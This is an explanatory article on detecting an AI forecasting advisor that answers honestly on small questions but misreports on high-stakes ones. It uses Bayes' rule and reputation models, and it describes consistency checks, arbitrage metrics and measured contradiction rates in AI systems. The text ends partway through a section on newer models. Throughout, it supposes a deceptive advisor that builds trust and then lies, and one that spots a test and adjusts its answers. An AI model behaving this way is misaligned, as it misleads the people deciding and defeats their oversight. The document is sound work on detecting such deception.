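# Detecting an AI advisor that answers high-stakes questions differently: consistency checks and change detection

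## Why a good record on small questions does not vouch for the large ones

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers people use to make decisions. The answers are usually probabilities of future events, such as a bank failing within a year, a drug passing its final trial, or a ceasefire holding until spring. People can check many of these answers afterwards and keep a record of how good they were. They naturally use that record to decide whether to trust the advisor again, but it is weaker evidence than it looks when the next question has much higher stakes, meaning that the decision based on the answer matters much more to the people deciding or to any aims the advisor has.

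A forecasting question resolves when its true answer becomes known and someone can score the forecast. This can take days or decades. In July 2026, a commercial forecasting system gave the blog Astral Codex Ten a 7% probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Nobody can score it until 2040, but a philanthropist deciding whether to fund research on colds would want to use it now.

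### What a forecasting record measures

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an advisor gives each of fifty events a probability of 80%, it is well calibrated at that level if about forty of them happen, and overconfident if only thirty do. Good calibration can take little skill. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, an advisor that says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

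The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is 0.18. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.152 for a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, though scores on different sets of questions are not comparable.

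By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the top system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. A more recent contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professionals at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

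### Strategic divergence and its look-alikes

A finance ministry might use an advisor for hundreds of routine forecasts, such as next month's inflation or next week's bond auction, and then ask it how likely a large bank is to fail within a year if the state withdraws its guarantee. The advisor might believe the chance is 30% but answer 5%, because it favours withdrawal and a low number would lead the state to withdraw the guarantee.

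Strategic divergence means reporting honestly on low-stakes questions but reporting something other than one's belief on high-stakes ones, in order to influence the decision. Here, a system's "belief" is the probability it would report if it had no aim concerning the decision. The aim might come from training that went wrong or from a person who tampered with the system, but the difference hardly matters for detection.

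Ordinary failures can produce the same wrong number. An honest advisor is sometimes wrong on important questions. A sycophantic system, one that tells users what they seem to want to hear, may also say 5%, but it would give a higher figure to a minister who plainly feared a collapse. A strategically divergent advisor skews its answers toward the decision it favours, whoever is asking.

When an AI advisor does worse on important questions, the hardest innocent explanation to rule out is that those questions are more difficult. They are often conditional, about what will happen if the government takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Important questions may also come with less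 outside information to draw on. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given, but there is no market price for a ministry's confidential plan. An honest advisor may therefore do worse as stakes rise, so a drop in accuracy on important questions is by itself poor evidence of a motive.

### The argument in Bayes' rule

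Astral Codex Ten counts it among the advantages of AI forecasters that "you don't need to treat them like an adversary". Perhaps so, but a forecasting record cannot be what establishes it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the reason exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the advisor is honest on every question, and D the hypothesis that it is just as able but will mislead when the stakes are high. Then

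P(D | record) / P(H | record) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(record | D) / P(record | H)]

The left side is the odds of D against H after seeing the record. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under each hypothesis. If the record contains only low-stakes questions, both kinds of advisor give the same answers, so the record is as probable under D as under H. The ratio is then 1, and the odds don't change however many questions there are.

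A good record feels reassuring because it is evidence that the advisor is competent. Suppose the ministry starts out giving 50% to the advisor being a bad forecaster, 45% to its being able and honest, and 5% to its being able and divergent. A long accurate record all but eliminates the bad forecaster, leaving about 90% for able and honest and 10% for able and divergent. The ministry is right to trust the advisor's competence more than before, but it should also think strategic divergence twice as likely, because an incompetent advisor could not have misled anyone skilfully. The odds that an able advisor is divergent rather than honest remain 1 to 9.

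This argument assumes that the two kinds of advisor answer small questions identically, but a real divergent advisor might slip. Suppose it mistakes one small question in a hundred for an important one and gives a false answer that the ministry can always recognise. Three hundred clean answers would then reduce the odds of D about twentyfold (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the ministry can recognise only one false answer in ten, the same reduction takes about three thousand questions. A record can therefore be evidence about motive, but only because a divergent advisor sometimes mistakes small questions for important ones, and an abler advisor presumably makes fewer such mistakes. This is one reason some experimenters vary how important a question appears and watch whether honesty changes.

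Game theorists use the same principle to study reputations. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a firm that announces what it will do and then may or may not do it. An honest firm keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic firm does whatever it prefers. When customers see the firm keep a promise, they become more confident that it is honest, and their confidence grows more if an opportunistic firm would have been likely to break that promise. They learn nothing about which kind of firm they face from a promise that either kind would have kept.

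In the model, an honest party can also fail to keep a promise. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses abroad then wiped out the surplus. One broken promise or bad forecast therefore does not prove opportunism or deceit.

### Sobel's advisor, who waits for the right moment

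We have so far assumed that the divergent advisor behaves well on small questions. Economists have shown that its own interest can lead it to do so. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so even those with bad motives have a reason to be reliable for a while. The theory also describes when they benefit from exploiting that credibility.

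Each round of the game concerns a new fact, coded 0 or 1, that bears on a decision. The advisor learns the fact and can report it truthfully or falsely without direct penalty. The decision maker acts on the report, then learns the fact when it becomes public and revises the probability that the advisor is honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises the result when the honest advisor always tells the truth and the bad one has interests opposed to the decision maker's. The bad advisor sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

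The outcome depends on how much each decision matters. Morris weights each round by its importance, and putting Sobel's hostile advisor into that two-round model gives a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Let a small decision of importance s come first and a large one of importance L come second. Let r, above one half, be the decision maker's probability that the advisor is honest. For each decision, the decision maker chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the importance of the decision times the squared distance between that number and the fact. The hostile advisor gains whatever the decision maker loses.

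On the large decision, with no future left to protect, the hostile advisor lies. The decision maker believes the message to degree r, so the lie earns L × r². Had the advisor already lied on the small decision, the decision maker would now ignore it and choose one half, which earns it only L × 1/4. The difference between these is what a clean reputation is worth. Lying on the small decision, when the decision maker expects the truth from everyone, earns s. So the hostile advisor tells the truth on the small decision whenever

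s < L × (r² − 1/4)

When r is 0.9, the bracket equals 0.56, so a hostile advisor will reliably tell the truth on the small decision as long as that decision matters less than 56% as much as the large one. Hostile and honest advisors then behave alike in the first round, so r is still 0.9 when the large decision arrives. The likelihood ratio of 1 therefore follows from the advisor's incentives and doesn't have to be assumed. When r is only 0.6, the bracket falls to 0.11. An advisor that people half distrust has little reputation to exploit and less reason to protect it, so patient deception is mostly a problem with advisors people already trust.

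The obvious remedy is to raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses relationships in which one party controls the stakes this way.

Unlike the advisor in this game, an AI forecaster may be able to exploit people's trust more than once. If the advisor sends "0" when the fact is 1, the lie is visible and no one trusts the advisor again. But when an event happens after the forecaster gave it a 5% chance, the result is surprising without proving that the forecaster lied, since events with a 5% chance do happen.

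Concern for reputation can also distort a good advisor's answers. Morris shows that a good advisor may lie in an early round to avoid sounding like one with a known bias, so that people will still listen later. If this concern is strong enough, the advisor's messages carry no information. Answers to small questions are then a poor guide even to a good advisor, though this seems less of a worry when the early answers are forecasts that someone will score.

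### Sellers who are honest about cheap goods

Online marketplaces face a similar problem. If a reputation system counts every sale equally, a seller can fill small orders honestly and use the resulting reputation to cheat on very large ones. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) calls this value imbalance and tests the tactic in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 1,000 products, most of them cheap. Three groups of 250 sellers competed. One was always honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one cheated on large sales while maintaining a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and always told each other the truth about it.

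Kerr and Cohen ran this market under five published reputation systems. The table shows the average cheater's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100% means that cheaters made more profit on average than honest sellers.

| Reputation system | What it goes by | Random cheaters | Cheaters on large sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | The buyer's own past dealings | 122% | 146% |
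| Beta Reputation System | All buyers' reports, each sale counting once | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | Own dealings, then others' reports if those are too few | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | Own dealings, then others' reports, with explicit room for ignorance | 82% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | A balance of trust units that moves with the value of each sale | 0% | 35% |

Under the three systems in the middle rows, random cheaters earned less than honest sellers, but selective cheaters, who chose when to cheat, earned more. Designers usually test these systems against simple cheats like the random ones. Under TRAVOS, selective cheaters earned more than twice what honest sellers did. Kerr and Cohen suspect that this is because a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller ignores other buyers' warnings. They picked the cheaters' parameters arbitrarily, so a seller who tuned them might earn even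 more. The figures come from one run per system, although Kerr and Cohen say results varied little between runs.

Basic Trunits held up because it weights sales by value. A seller must put up trust units in proportion to the size of a sale and loses them by cheating, so a hundred honest sales of pencils do not earn enough units for one fraudulent sale of a car. The equivalent for an AI advisor would be a record in which important questions count for more. That helps only if enough important questions have resolved, which is easier to achieve in a marketplace, where there are many sales and each gets a verdict within two weeks. Weighting also doesn't solve what Kerr and Cohen call the exit problem. A seller about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation, and nearly all the systems, including Basic Trunits, are vulnerable to cheating by such a seller. An advisor that cares about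 one decision above all others is in a similar position, because it has little use for its reputation after that decision.

### Two traces of a switch

If the record on small questions cannot reveal the advisor's motive, the evidence has to come from its answers to the important ones. An advisor that switches its behavior on important questions may give answers that are inconsistent with its others. Suppose a junior analyst at the ministry had asked the advisor, in a routine batch, how likely the bank was to fail within six months without the guarantee, and the advisor had said 15%. It now tells the minister that the chance of failure within a year is 5%. Every failure within six months is also a failure within a year, so the two numbers cannot both be right, and the ministry can see this the day it gets the answer, without waiting to see whether the bank fails. The ministry cannot conclude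 that the advisor is lying, because Yuan and colleagues observe that AI forecasters commonly break even rules this basic when they answer each question separately.

The other trace is a shift in scored performance, where calibration or accuracy worsens as stakes rise or from some date onward. Detecting it does require the questions to resolve, and a single outcome is very weak evidence. If the advisor's estimate of 30% was sound, the bank has a 70% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the false answer of 5% gets a better Brier score (0.0025) than the honest 30% would have (0.09). On average, the false answer scores worse by the squared difference between the advisor's stated probability and its actual estimate, here 0.0625. In a record of a thousand otherwise honest answers, that worsens the mean score by about 0.00006. The shift is detectable only if someone scores the important answers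 separately from the rest, or the recent ones separately from the old, and has enough of them to compare.

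## How a consistency check defines and measures a contradiction

The ministry could spot the contradiction between its advisor's 15% and 5% without knowing anything about the bank. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for systems whose answers nobody can yet grade.

### Related questions must have related answers

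A consistency check is a set of related questions together with a rule that correct answers to them must obey. Fluri and colleagues write it with two relations. P holds among the questions, and a person can verify it by reading them. Q must then hold among the true answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are the questions and the y's are their true answers. The tester doesn't know the y's, and so substitutes the system's answers for them and checks whether Q holds. If it doesn't, the answers contain a violation. The true answers would satisfy Q, so at least one of the system's answers must be wrong.

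Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Its probability that Argentina survives the group stage must then be at least 50%. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but the check does not show which. A number is wrong here if it differs from the "true answer", which is the probability that a forecaster with an accurate picture of the world, including what is still uncertain, would state.

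The contradiction proves that there is an error, but the ministry cannot tell from it alone whether the error lies in the 5% given to the minister or the 15% given to the analyst. Finding no contradiction would not prove that the advisor makes no errors, however many sets of answers the ministry checked. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real mistake, and accept that they will miss mistakes that break no such rule.

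The framework also applies to outputs other than probabilities. A chess engine should give a position the same value after the two sides swap pieces and places, and even a beginner can check this for an engine that beats every human. When the same researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions, it sometimes denied bail to a defendant but granted it after they made the defendant's criminal record worse. They also envision using such tests to detect lies, assuming that true answers are easier to keep consistent.

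### An idea from software testing

Software engineers usually test a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but many programs have no test oracle, or source of right answers. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that a path is the shortest could be as hard as finding it. But if every link can be travelled both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program again with the ends swapped, and if the distances differ, the program has a fault.

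A correct answer can be a good place to start looking for faults. In another of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports position 6. But a bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the bug, because the program reports that neither is in the list.

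*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines the rule in such a test as a necessary property of the program over a sequence of inputs and outputs. A correct program must have this property, but a faulty one may have it too. For example, a program that always returned a distance of zero would pass a test that swaps the two ends and expects the same distance.

### Ten rules for probabilities

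*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks for yes-or-no forecasts. In the table, A, B and C are events, and f(A) is the forecaster's stated probability for A. Each example is a set of answers that breaks the rule.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 | Rain tomorrow 40%, no rain tomorrow 70% |
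| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(B), if A and B mean the same | The shop opens before noon 20%, the shop opens in the morning 35% |
| Consequence | f(A) ≤ f(B), if A implies B | Snow this Tuesday 30%, snow this week 20% |
| And-or | f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B) | Anna comes to dinner 60%, Ben comes 50%, at least one comes 80%, both come 50% |
| And | f(A and B) is at least f(A) + f(B) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of f(A) and f(B) | The team wins on Saturday 70%, wins on Wednesday 60%, wins both 20% |
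| Or | f(A or B) is at least the larger of f(A) and f(B), and at most f(A) + f(B) and at most 1 | The flight is late 20%, is cancelled 5%, is late or cancelled 30% |
| But | f(A or B) = f(A) + f(B but not A) | The bus is late 30%, the train is late but the bus is not 20%, at least one is late 40% |
| Conditional | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) | Rain on Saturday 50%, match cancelled if it rains 40%, rain and a cancelled match 30% |
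| Double conditional | f(A) × f(B given A) × f(C given A and B) = f(A and B and C) | She applies 80%, gets an interview if she applies 50%, gets the job if interviewed 50%, all three 35% |
| Expected evidence | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) | The picnic goes ahead 80%, if it rains 10%, if it stays dry 90%, rain 50% |

The checks overlap, but some are stricter than others. The answers about Anna and Ben satisfy the "and" rule and the "or" rule, and only the and-or rule catches them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By the formulas above, it also passes consequence, and-or, "and" and "or", so a tester who used only these seven of the ten checks could give this useless forecaster a perfect score. The forecaster fails "but", because 50% plus 50% is 100%, not 50%, and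 it fails the two conditional checks, because multiplying 50% by itself gives less than 50%.

Fluri and colleagues asked models how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by each of several years, a number that can't fall over time. They also tested whether the models' forecasts obey Bayes' rule by comparing f(A given B) × f(B) with f(B given A) × f(A), two ways of calculating the probability that both events happen. One could also ask a forecaster which of two events is more likely, then compare the reply with the probabilities it gave for each.

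### Why contradictory probabilities lose money

Probabilities are never perfectly steady. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next has broken the paraphrase rule, but this is too small a violation to justify rejecting the model. A useful check must therefore measure the size of a violation, and an old argument about betting provides a way to do that.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". In the encyclopedia's example, someone gives probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial, and will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true and another 51 cents for the opposite bet. They pay $1.02 for the pair, which returns exactly $1. If the two probabilities added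 up to less than one, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by buying the bets instead of selling them.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces exactly those numbers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the theorem in this form. Such probabilities are called coherent. Once a set of answers is coherent, no further test of the same answers can find a fault in their logic, but the distribution behind them may still be badly wrong or made up.

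Philosophers disagree about what Ramsey meant to show and whether the argument proves that people's beliefs should follow the laws of probability. A tester does not need to settle this, because the bets are imaginary and are used only to measure the contradiction.

### The arbitrage metric

The bettor's guaranteed profit is a natural measure of a contradiction's size, but it has no limit if the bookmaker never changes prices, because the bettor can repeat the same trade forever. Andrews therefore caps the total stake at one dollar and measures the largest profit the bettor can then guarantee. Paleka and colleagues let the prices move instead. Their arbitrage metric is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster's probabilities in a market that pays by a logarithmic rule introduced by the economist Robin Hanson.

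In such a market, the bettor picks a new price. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to r earns log r − log p dollars if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it does not, using natural logarithms. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 18 cents if the event happens and loses about 22 cents otherwise. With each further move in the same direction, the bettor can gain less and lose more, which limits profits.

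Now suppose that a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite. The bettor moves the price of the event to r and the price of its opposite to 1 − r, so that the new prices add up to one. If the event happens, the first market pays log r − log p. The second pays log r − log(1 − q), because the price of the opposite not happening has gone from 1 − q to r. Together these come to

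2 log r − log(p(1 − q))

and if the event does not happen, the two markets together pay

2 log(1 − r) − log((1 − p)q)

A higher r raises the profit in one case and lowers it in the other. The bettor wants the largest profit that is certain, and finds it at the r that makes the two amounts equal. That r satisfies

r / (1 − r) = √(p(1 − q)) / √((1 − p)q)

Putting it back into either expression gives the size of the violation:

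V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When q equals 1 − p, the two square roots are p and 1 − p. They add up to one, so the logarithm is zero and there is no violation.

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.3 ≈ 0.5477. They sum to 0.9949, so V ≈ 0.010. The bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes one cent whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues base their threshold on this case, counting a set of answers as failing when V is 0.01 or more. They admit that any threshold is a choice. Theirs corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

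Two answers to the same question need only a small change to the formula, with q and 1 − q trading places:

V = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

This also gives the right figure for the ministry's advisor. When the advisor answers 15% for six months and 5% for a year, the bettor does best by moving both prices to about 8.8%. That guarantees a profit of 0.030, three times the threshold, and the bettor earns far more if the bank fails in the second half of the year. The 8.8% is only a compromise between the two answers, so it is also wrong if the advisor told the analyst what it believed and misled the minister.

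The conditional check involves three markets, because the forecaster also prices a bet on B given A, which is cancelled if A does not happen. The result still has the same form as the paraphrase formula, with f(A) × f(B given A) as one answer and f(A and B) as the other. For checks with no convenient formula, Paleka and colleagues find the best prices numerically.

### Equal gaps that are not equally serious

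In their earlier work, Fluri and colleagues measured a violation of negation by how far the probabilities given to an event and its opposite were from adding up to one. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 are then as bad as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, since each pair misses by 0.1. But in the second pair, giving the event an 89% chance implies an 11% chance of its opposite, which the forecaster puts at 1%. Insurance against the opposite would cost eleven times as much at 11% as at 1%. The arbitrage metric for this pair is 0.057, nearly six times the figure for 0.5 and 0.6.

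This matters for high-stakes advice because disasters are usually unlikely. To get a government to ignore a danger, an advisor might report 1% when its actual estimate was 11%, and a linear measure would score this the same as a change from 60% to 50%. The drawback of the extra sensitivity is that small disagreements between very low numbers also count for more. If an honest advisor answered 0.1% and 2% to two wordings of the same question, V would be 0.012, just over the threshold.

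Paleka and colleagues also use a frequentist metric, which treats probabilities as frequencies in repeated trials. It compares the forecaster with an imaginary one that simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster is honest and has an accurate model, but its answers vary by chance. The standard deviation of an answer near p is √(p(1 − p)/n), so answers near 0 or 1 should vary less than answers near one half. For negation, the metric is

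v = |f(A) + f(not A) − 1| / √(f(A)(1 − f(A)) + f(not A)(1 − f(not A)) + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Multiplying v by √n gives the number of standard deviations by which the answers miss the rule. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400 and reject a set of answers that misses by more than 2.58 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. They chose these settings so the test would roughly agree with the arbitrage threshold. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail.

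The table shows the measures for four pairs of answers. The middle columns show the profit the bettor can guarantee, first with Andrews's cap on the stake and then under the logarithmic rule.

| Answers | Gap | Sure profit per dollar staked | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for an event, 51% for its opposite | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
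| 50% for an event, 60% for its opposite | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 2.9 |
| 15% for failure within six months, 5% within a year | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 4.8 |
| 89% for an event, 1% for its opposite | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 6.1 |

Capping the stake gives a linear measure again, at least for pairs like these. But Andrews's method tests every consequence of the laws of probability at once, for any collection of events whose logical connections the tester knows, whereas the ten checks cover only selected consequences.

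The frequentist metric is better for judging whether a contradiction is more than noise. It also tracked forecasters' accuracy more closely. Averaged over all ten checks, its correlation with their Brier scores was 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 on questions made from news articles, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the arbitrage metric. The arbitrage metric did slightly better on the conditional check, however. Paleka and colleagues also tested only a small range of forecasters.

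The 400 simulations are the weak point for detecting deception. Paleka and colleagues did not estimate that number from any real system, and they leave measuring how much a particular forecaster's answers vary to later work. A ministry would need that measurement for its own advisor, because a gap of 4.8 standard deviations for an imaginary forecaster may be ordinary for a real one. The arbitrage metric is still useful for adding up violations of different rules, because it expresses all of them as money.

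### Building the sets of questions

Testing at scale requires thousands of related questions, and Paleka and colleagues automated most of the work. They started with three collections of base questions: 242 from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, 1,000 made from news articles, and a third set written by a language model about events up to 2028. The answers to the first two collections were already known, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy.

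GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote the variants. Some checks need only one base question, which the model negates or rewords. Others combine two questions. Random pairs can produce absurd questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%, so a language model scored 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check.

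Another call to a language model verified that each set had the intended logical structure. The instructions for the consequence check include an example that asks whether "at least half of humanity will live in Asia by 2050" implies "Asia will have at least three billion people by 2050". The verifier must reject this pair because nobody knows the world's population in 2050, although the implication would hold at today's population of about eight billion. It must also reject a variant that only makes the original vaguer. It may accept one that lowers the threshold for an epidemic from 15 infections per 100,000 people to 10, because every outbreak that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

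The forecaster then answered each question in a separate query, with its resolution criteria but without the related questions, because a system that sees related questions together can avoid contradicting itself. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, it broke the negation rule much less often. Paleka and colleagues also had the combined questions written in ordinary language, because an unnatural format might make a model behave differently. An advisor that recognised a test by its format could adjust its answers accordingly.

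Finally, the researchers scored each set with both metrics. They gave most forecasters 5,000 sets, 500 for each check. A ministry worried about one question would need far fewer, since the same method can build related questions around a single one. Paleka and colleagues estimate that generating and answering a set for each of the ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model, which would cost about two cents with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

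### Where an honest advisor can fail

A contradiction proves that an answer is wrong only if P holds among the questions. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may still describe different events. A question's detailed resolution criteria can also conflict with its title. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030. If people landed in June 2030, the answer would be no by the title and yes by the criteria. If someone reworded the title alone, an honest forecaster could give the two versions different probabilities without either being wrong.

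Questions about decisions are ambiguous in a less obvious way. "How likely is the bank to fail if the state withdraws its guarantee?" can be about the effect of the withdrawal or about what news of it would suggest about the bank. If the state withdraws guarantees only from banks it knows to be sound, news of a withdrawal is reassuring, even if the withdrawal itself makes failure more likely. The conditional rule in the table holds only when the question is about the news, so a forecaster that answers about the effect could break the rule without making a mistake.

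A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If an advisor publicly gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank close to failure. If it gives a 5% chance, they may stay calm and the bank may be nearly safe. Each forecast could be accurate once people have heard it, so two copies of an honest advisor could answer the same question with 5% and 60%. Fluri and colleagues say their framework does not currently handle such cases, because it questions copies of the model in parallel and does not account for multiple self-fulfilling answers. They consider the problem critical for systems used for high-stakes decisions, where someone is likely to act on the forecast.

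## How often AI systems contradict themselves without meaning to

The ministry's advisor gave the bank a 15% chance of failing within six months and a 5% chance of failing within a year. To interpret this contradiction, the ministry needs to know the background violation rate, which is how often an advisor that isn't trying to deceive breaks a consistency check through error or randomness. Since 2023, researchers have measured such rates in chess engines, legal models and forecasters. The researchers gave these systems no reason to mislead anyone, so the contradictions were presumably unintentional.

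### A chess engine and two legal models

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1, a sure loss, to 1, a sure win. They ran it in a deterministic mode, so none of its contradictions came from chance. For three of their four checks, they used 400,000 positions from a database of games. They compared Leela's ratings before and after swapping the two sides, playing the only legal move, or playing the move Leela itself recommended. For the fourth check, they rotated and reflected 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where the board's orientation makes no difference.

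Leela was consistent most of the time, but its worst failures were severe. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Swapping the sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance once that move was played. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

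Random sampling also missed many of the worst contradictions. The researchers replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new positions from those that produced the largest contradictions so far. For a stronger version of Leela, this raised the share of positions with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%, and two reruns gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The increase applies only to large contradictions, since the algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 overall (8.9%, against 15.0% for random sampling). A ministry that searches hard for contradictions around one important question should therefore expect to find worse ones than random testing would find, even if its advisor is honest.

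The legal experiments had similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 defendants, using each defendant's original record and ten altered versions of it. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

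### Forecasters in 2023 and 2024

Fluri and colleagues found far more contradictions in forecasts. They called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly violated negation in 10.9% of 175 pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 52.6%. For reworded questions, the rates were 12.5% and 30.8%. For quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, such as sports records, they were 16.0% and 42.0%.

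GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule in 58.8% of cases, only slightly less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, at 68.6%. Comparing these rates with those for negation is misleading because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the discrepancy. A discrepancy of 4 percentage points was therefore enough for a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while negation required 20.

The researchers asked the models identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

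A year later, Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They used a stricter threshold, an arbitrage metric of 0.01, so their failure rates are not comparable with those from 2023. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check, and how strongly violations of that check correlated with Brier scores across the forecasters that did at least as well as answering 50% to every question. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

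| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
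| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The ministry's two answers about the bank break the consequence rule, which o1-mini failed in 18% to 27% of cases. Their arbitrage metric is 0.030, which would have been unremarkable for o1-mini, since its average on this check was 0.03 even counting the pairs it passed.

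The correlations vary so much that only the two conditional checks look like reliable signs of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They left out the worst forecasters because including them would have exaggerated the result. A model's error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the averaged arbitrage metric.

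### Newer models

By 2026, the rate of unintended contradictions depended heavily on the AI system and the consistency rule being tested. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. Another model wrote related questions for each one, including its opposite, sets of rival outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next.

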